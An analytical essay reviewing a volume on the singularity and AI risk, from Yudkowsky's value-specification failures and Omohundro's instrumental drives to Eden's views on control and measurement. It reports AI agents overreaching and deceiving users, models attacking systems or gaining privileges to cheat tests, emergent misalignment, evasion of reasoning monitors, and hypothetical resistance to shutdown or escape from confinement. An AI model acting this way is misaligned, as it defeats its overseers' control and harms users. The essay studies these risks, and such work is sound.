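In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) argue that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so a superintelligence need not share our emotions, our attachment to a body or our reasons to cooperate. They cite evolution and markets as examples of powerful optimisers that do not resemble a human mind.

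In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) concludes from the same variety that it is pointless to ask what "AIs" in general will want. Engineers choose a bridge design that they can show will carry the load, rather than arguing that bridges tend to stay up. Yudkowsky also names the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the mistake of reasoning that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. This reasoning leaves out whether the machine would want to bake them. Predictions that AI will wipe us out or cure our diseases often leave out the same step.

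Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing. Someone who programs a machine to bring about communism, for instance, has made a means into the machine's goal, so the machine can't abandon communism on learning that it makes people miserable. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what its builders think it does. Yudkowsky's example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognise happiness in faces and voices, and that engineers then hard-wire the result as the machines' goal. While such a machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by helping people, so early tests would not reveal that a powerful version could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard disputed the analogy and had by 2004 proposed a different system, in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of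 happiness.

Both chapters illustrate this kind of failure with a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The tanks appear on sunny days in the version Muehlhauser and Helm quote, and on cloudy days in Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal.

The philosopher Colin Allen compares Yudkowsky's advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He complains that the chapter cites nothing after 2004 and jumps straight from a small neural network to a superhuman machine. A machine that reasons by explicit rules might fail differently from one that learns from data, he says, so we need to know how a superhuman machine would be built before we can judge the risk. Allen's objections don't refute Yudkowsky, whose two kinds of failure he accepts, but he was right that the way the machine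 is built would matter.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train them further. Nobody has to define happiness for them, and a current model can easily explain why a galaxy of smiley faces isn't what Hibbard wanted. This removes much of the Golem Genie's literal-mindedness and makes values much easier to specify, but it doesn't ensure that a model will adopt those values, act on them and keep them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, some of them claims that AI should enslave humans. It had learned about human values from text, but narrow further training was enough to change its behaviour.

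Robin Hanson raises a political objection that would remain even if engineers solved this problem. In his commentary on Muehlhauser and Salamon, he compares people who would hold back progress until they can fix future machines' values to totalitarians. Their approach would require either that every team agree on good values or that the first team to succeed stop all the others. Hanson distrusts the concentration of power that this requires. He objects to the proposed remedy but gives no reason to think the danger is smaller.

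### Subgoals

A machine might be dangerous even if its goal were innocent. In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, Steve Omohundro (2012) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good opponents. It is rational in the economist's sense, meaning that it assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

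Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose goal is to win chess games. It will resist being unplugged, because it could then win no more games. It will also resist its owners adding draughts to its goal, because it would then play less chess. It has a reason to break into other computers, which would improve its play, and to rob people at cash machines, since money buys chess books and hardware. Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives" and expects them with nearly any goal, because nearly any goal requires time, space, matter and energy. Designers can counteract a drive, but they have to do so deliberately.

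Omohundro argues that a real machine would be this rational because rivals can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. He expects self-modifying machines to repair such weaknesses.

Banning bad behaviour one act at a time doesn't work well. If the robot's designers make it avoid going within ten feet of a cash machine, it can rob people slightly further away. If they make it avoid using force, it can hire someone else to use it. Omohundro instead proposes "Safe-AI Scaffolding". Engineers would start with limited systems that run only on certain hardware, for a fixed time and with a fixed amount of energy, and that switch themselves off if anything unexpected happens. They would prove mathematically that each system very probably stays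 within its limits, then use it to help design a more powerful one. Omohundro concedes that such a proof depends on an accurate model of the hardware, and that a system with a motive to escape would look for mistakes in the model.

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach open their commentary by objecting that nobody can count the computations in a worm's 302 neurons, let alone in a human brain, and that raw computing power doesn't produce intelligence. This objection is relevant to when superintelligent machines might arrive, but not to what goals they would have. They also accuse Omohundro of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is assuming that a machine will do something because it can. The charge fails because he derives the robot's motive from its goal.

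Allen and Wallach's better objection is to Omohundro's central premise. They argue that the selfish utility-maximiser is a poor model of real agents, since even bacteria cooperate and organisms often do well with simple rules of thumb. If AI systems also turn out to be collections of habits, Omohundro's drives might be weak or absent. Allen and Wallach also doubt that crime would maximise the chess robot's expected utility. They are surely right about a robot that the police can catch, since it couldn't play chess once confiscated, but this argument weakens as the machine becomes more powerful.

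Recent AI behaviour gives Omohundro some support. CyberScoop describes models cheating in AISI's tests, including by attacking unrelated systems, or gaining extra privileges on them, to complete a task. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into computers for the same reason. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. So agents can seek forbidden means without being the perfect maximisers of Omohundro's theory. However, a list of incidents doesn't show how common they are, and overstepping during a task falls far short of resisting shutdown.

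### Investors

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity*, the economist James Miller (2012) asks why a company would build something that might kill its shareholders. He considers three possible outcomes: the company fails, it creates profitable AI, or its AI undergoes an intelligence explosion that makes money worthless, either by killing everyone or by making everyone rich.

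Here is an example with invented numbers. An investor has $100. A government bond will pay back $105. Shares in the company will pay $300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. After a singularity, the bond and the shares are equally worthless. The company can follow one of three plans:

| Plan | Failure | Profitable AI | Deadly singularity | Expected value of shares if money survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
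| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | $120 |
| B | 6% | 4% | 90% | $120 |
| C | 3% | 4% | 93% | $171 |

A small investor can't change which plan the company follows, so they only need to consider whether the shares beat the bond in futures where money still matters. Under plan B, those futures have a total probability of 10%, and the shares pay off in 40% of them, the same as under plan A. The investor is therefore indifferent between a safe company and one that will probably kill everybody. Plan C is the most attractive to the investor because it replaces half of plan B's business failures with human extinction.

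Miller considers the objection that people would pay a great deal for even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and answers that they don't seem to. Many people who believe in a singularity, including Miller, buy holidays and candy with money they could give to an organisation they expect to reduce the danger.

The problem gets worse if the company can choose whether to set off an intelligence explosion. Investors want it to choose profit instead. They will believe a promise to hold back if the company's AI would kill everyone, but not if it would create a utopia, because everyone, including the investors, would prefer the utopia. A company looking for capital therefore has a reason to make its software incompatible with methods for Friendly AI, which leaves everyone worse off if an explosion then happens by accident.

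Competition adds a separate incentive. Suppose that several companies must decide how powerful to make their AI, and none knows how much power is too much. If the limit is low, some rival will probably destroy the world anyway, and one company's caution makes no difference. Its decision matters only if the limit is high, and then more power is the better choice. Each company reasons this way and expects the others to do the same, which pushes all of them towards more power.

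Hanson accepts Miller's logic ("This is all true") but calls the assumptions extreme and unlikely. Miller imagines one publicly traded company that builds the whole system in one go and remakes the world overnight. Hanson thinks a private company is more likely to attempt something so ambitious. He notes that 83.2% of private companies are managed by a controlling shareholder, who would probably take account of futures in which money is worthless. This considerably weakens Miller's argument about small investors, but it doesn't affect his argument about competition, which applies even to an owner who badly wants to survive.

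The Bayesian Investor review complains instead that small investors would hardly know about such a project, or be able to tell it from others that had gone nowhere. But investors who have never heard of the danger would still ignore it, just like those who have calculated that it doesn't affect the return.

### The view from the AI profession

The volume's sceptical part opens with the short *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, by the AI researchers Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. They chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for their professional association, the AAAI, and the panel met at Asilomar in California in 2009. They record overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. It also suggested telling the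 public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

The editors assigned the replies to Arel and Vinge, who were unlikely to find the panel's scepticism reassuring. Arel's chapter treats conflict as inescapable, and Vinge had done much to popularise the idea of the singularity. The panel's scepticism carries some weight as evidence because its members knew the systems of their day better than most of the volume's authors did. But the panel's summary of expert opinion doesn't show where the arguments about smiley faces, chess robots or rival companies go wrong. The panel also couldn't have examined agents like those in METR's list, which acted outside their users' intentions on a small scale. The research on verification that the panel requested is still unfinished.

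## Eden's own positions on AI risk

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden answers people who, unlike the AAAI panel, thought the subject too silly to discuss. He paid for the research himself, and his think tank, Sapience, published the report. The board included James Moor and David Pearce, who had written the volume's overview with Eden, and Anders Sandberg, whose list of possible limits Loosemore and Goertzel had tried to answer.

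Eden called the 2016 report the first in a series, but *Disruptive Technology*, a list of publications on his website, includes no second part and nothing newer on AI. The only later item is another Sapience report, on the value of currencies, which he wrote with Yaron Katzir and revised in December 2024.

### The complaint about dismissal

Eden argues that people who mock AI concerns as fantasy make the debate look illegitimate and create the false impression that experts disagree about whether the subject matters. He cites an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He says that if there is any truth in the concerns, governments need a policy.

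He blames much of the mockery on confusion. Critics attack the plot of *Terminator*, in which a hateful machine hunts people down, although nearly all serious authors reject that scenario. Journalists also mix up the two scenarios from the overview, attaching fears about machines to enhanced humans and vice versa.

Eden's thesis is modest and correct, since refuting a film doesn't refute Omohundro. But weak criticism of a claim doesn't make it true, and Eden overreaches when he compares the dispute to the one over climate change. He says experts largely agree about when human-level AI will arrive, but he cites no survey, and experts could agree on the date without agreeing that AI is dangerous. He also calls for reasoned debate but ends by complaining about "opinionated philistines".

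The volume has better critics than the people who attack films. Eden says in one sentence that many of these better critics regard the singularity as a religious idea, then moves on to Chaisson without answering them.

### Is it a religion?

In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines forecasts that people will live on as software. She discusses Kurzweil, Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, and calls their outlook "techno-supernaturalism". It closely parallels religion. The twelfth-century rabbi Maimonides taught that the body merely carries the soul, and that nobody on Earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come. Bostrom similarly writes of a posthuman joy that we "cannot fathom".

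Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces such beliefs to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. That may explain why they appeal to people, but a belief with religious origins can still be true. Proudfoot's argument about personal identity is a stronger objection.

The people she criticizes think that a person is a pattern of information, so you survive if a computer runs the pattern of your brain. Suppose that Ann dies and an engineer starts two copies of her, B and C. If both B and C are Ann, then B is C. But B might live on the web while C occupies a robot near another star, and they would soon have different experiences. Starting only one copy would avoid this case in practice, but the theory would still be inconsistent.

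Proudfoot considers a solution that Jack Copeland, later a member of Sapience's board, suggested to her. In fuzzy logic, statements can be partly true, so "B is Ann" and "C is Ann" could each be half true while "B is C" is false, without contradiction. But it's hard to say what a half-true identity would be, and people who hope to survive death presumably want it to be more than half true that they survive. Upgrades are also a problem, because if a person is nothing more than a pattern, changing the pattern replaces the person.

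Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime wouldn't be him, but he still believes that he is a pattern. Proudfoot calls this faith, in Voltaire's sense of believing what seems false to one's understanding.

In a commentary, Francis Heylighen accepts the religious parallels but dismisses the logic as "analytic nitpicking". He thinks he is the same person as forty years ago because his body and personality have continued without a break. Electronics that gradually replaced his body parts might therefore preserve him, while a copy made decades after his death would not. His account of survival is more plausible than the pattern theory, but the charge of nitpicking is unfair, because anyone about to give up their body for a copy has a practical interest in whether they will survive.

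Proudfoot's argument weakens the promise of immortality but does not affect the case for AI risk. She even adds to that case when she asks why future machines would bother to resurrect us and suggests that they might feel no more obligation to humans than we feel to millipedes. Eden uses almost the same comparison as a warning.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, object to the forecast of superintelligent machines itself. Fideism means holding a belief with little or no evidence for it. In the published chapter, which they wrote with Paul Bello, they examine an argument that Good began and Chalmers refined:

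1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is, it will create AI above the human level.
3. If there is AI above the human level, it will create superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a rational believer needs only to show that each premise is at least probable. Bringsjord and colleagues deny that anyone has done this. They point out that human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, which could make the first premise false. They add that a toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine at conversation. They say that no machine in 2012 could write a program for a simple function from its mathematical definition, as beginning students do. They also complain that believers never explain what a superhuman machine would have that people lack, apart from speed.

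Michael Anissimov replies that decades of cognitive science give no reason to think that brains do anything an ordinary computer can't. He is probably right, but the bare possibility that he is wrong shows that the premise isn't certain. It doesn't show that the premise is improbable, as the charge of fideism requires. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that their first attempt to show this "isn't much of an argument", and its main examples have since failed, because language models can hold conversations and write programs far harder than those in an introductory class. Vinge, in the other commentary, had already guessed that the programming task was feasible in 2012. He also answers the complaint about speed by arguing that a machine that matched a human mind and ran much faster would already be superhuman in a weak sense.

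Their test is also a poor guide to policy. Suppose the first of the three premises has a probability of 0.7, and each later one has the same probability if the one before it happens. Each premise is probable, but the chance of superintelligence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Someone who declined to believe in the singularity on those odds could still want precautions. Bringsjord and colleagues set this kind of reasoning aside in a note about Pascal's wager, but Vinge recommends it, suggesting that we plan for several scenarios and watch for early signs of each. That is a better defence of Eden's thesis than Eden gives, because it doesn't require policy makers to believe any forecast.

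### Indifference and malevolence

Eden holds that the danger of AI comes from indifference. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human traits such as malice, empathy and a wish for independence won't appear in a machine spontaneously.
2. So a superintelligence will probably neither hate people nor care about them.
3. Powerful beings that don't care about weaker ones harm them when it suits their purposes.
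4. So a superintelligence could be deadly without any malice.

He supports the third step with examples. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because anyone wants to enslave pigs. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. He adds that the wider the gap in intelligence, the greater the indifference is likely to be. This is doubtful, since people eat pigs but keep cats as pets, and cats aren't noticeably more intelligent than pigs. But the argument depends only on indifference being dangerous, and the examples show that it can be.

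Eden's category of indifference also includes a well-meaning machine that doesn't understand human values and decides to put everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. This stretches the word, because such a machine cares about people but makes a terrible mistake. That is the problem of specifying values that Yudkowsky describes.

The first premise has held up least well. Eden appeals to Occam's razor, arguing that we shouldn't assume a machine will have human emotions without a reason to expect them. This was sensible advice about a machine that engineers program from scratch. But a language model learns from the writing of people who were often spiteful, kind or ambitious, so it can learn how malicious people talk and act without its developers adding malice.

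Jan Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code shows how this can matter. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, although the fine-tuning data contained no such claims. In a control experiment, they changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether supplying the code looked like a betrayal of the user, and it presumably learned what betrayal looks like from human writing.

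Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varies from question to question. A model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits the idea that narrow training partly draws on tendencies the model already had.

Eden's first premise is strictly true, because traits that come from training aren't spontaneous. But his second step no longer follows from it, because a model trained on human text may pick up something like hostility, and may equally pick up something like concern for people. Eden is still right that the idea of a robot uprising is a poor guide to the danger, but developers have to test for hostile behaviour rather than rule it out as a human projection.

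### Nuclear power, genetic engineering and a ban

Eden also says that the risk of AI is "essentially like" that of any powerful technology. Treaties limit the production of weapons-grade nuclear material and the sale of the machinery for making it. In the 1970s, biologists worried that recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, might create deadly germs. They voluntarily paused certain experiments, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar drew up safety guidelines so that research could continue. Eden cites a study by Katja Grace that found similar concerns about AI. The one large difference was that the dangers at Asilomar seemed immediate, while experts expected human-level AI to be at least fifteen years away, and most of those years have now passed.

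The comparison shows that precautions needn't be hostile to science, but it is less useful for designing them. Eden quotes Isaac Asimov on safety devices that cut the power to a tool when current leaks. A drill can't try to bypass its circuit breaker, whereas AI agents have done something close to that in AISI's tests. Eden himself thinks it may be impossible to control agents more intelligent than their makers, and nobody says that about reactors.

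Eden opposes a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. He argues that a ban would probably fail and would push the work underground, where independent programmers and private laboratories would continue unmonitored. His own example of genetic engineering counts somewhat against this, since by his account everyone observed the moratorium in that field. However, that moratorium was voluntary and narrow, and AI offers far greater commercial and military rewards.

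Eden's objection is much stronger against a ban on ideas or small experiments, which need only a few people and ordinary computers, than against a ban on the largest training runs. Developers train the leading models on huge numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to conceal, so governments could probably detect many violations of a ban on those runs.

### Control and proof

Eden closes with three open questions, beginning with whether people can control AI. He is pessimistic about confining a superintelligence to isolated hardware. Vinge had pointed out that a mind running millions of times faster than its captors could give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Eden finds an "oracle" that answers only yes or no more promising. Companies instead sell agents that browse the web and run code, because customers want the work done. Eden foresaw this pressure,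 arguing that any method of control would need worldwide enforcement because states and companies could gain by dropping it.

Developers have only partial control over current models. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade monitors of its written reasoning when testers told it to, although it was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

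Eden sees two obstacles to Friendly AI. People disagree about what is good, and even if they agreed, Eden argues, work in formal methods has shown that it is "largely impossible" to guarantee that a particular program does what its makers want. Eden worked in formal methods for years, but this claim is too strong. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular program if they write it with a proof in mind.

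In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The code has about 8,700 lines, and the proof assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert, which translates C into machine code, comes with a similar proof. Eden's own tools check automatically whether a Java program follows a given design, though they examine the program's structure rather than everything it does when it runs.

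These successes don't transfer easily to AI. The makers of seL4 could write down exactly what it should do, but nobody has an exact specification of "good for people". A language model's behaviour also comes from billions of learned numbers rather than a few thousand readable instructions. So Eden's pessimism is more justified for AI than for programs in general. Engineers may still prove narrower claims about the software around a model, such as that it never grants access to certain files, which is closer to Omohundro's proposal.

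### Machines or enhanced humans

Eden's second question is whether machines or enhanced humans will reach superintelligence first. Machines are far ahead. Developers release better models every few months, while Pearce himself thought that proper trials of genetic enhancement would take decades.

Eden thinks that whether machines or enhanced humans prevail may make the difference between the best and the worst development in human history, because authors usually describe the machine scenario as a dystopia and the human one as a utopia. This conflicts with his argument about indifference, which he applies to any superintelligence, whether "artificial, posthuman, alien, or whatnot". If enhanced humans might treat the rest of us like ants, their victory wouldn't guarantee utopia. They would also inherit human malice, so the premise that such traits won't appear spontaneously doesn't show that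 enhanced humans would be safe.

### Measuring progress

The third question is whether we can prove that AIs are becoming more intelligent. Some critics said that each advance was a minor application of old technology and that AI systems remained narrow and brittle. Eden wanted a measure that could settle the matter. He discusses one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

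intelligence = sum over environments of 2⁻ᴷ × V

V is the agent's expected score in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The definition is precise, but no program can calculate K in every case, so nobody can use the formula directly to rank real systems.

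Evaluators now use more practical measures. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR has found that this length doubles within months. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that evaluators can check. A model with a horizon of one working day still fails half the tasks of that length, so a company can't leave it alone for a day and trust the result.

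The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is broader because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. It shows which models are more capable overall, but a score twice as high doesn't mean twice the intelligence.

METR's finding counts against the critics Eden had in mind, because narrow and brittle systems wouldn't keep completing longer and longer tasks. Whether it proves that intelligence is growing depends on how intelligence is defined, because both measures leave out abilities that nobody has designed a test for.
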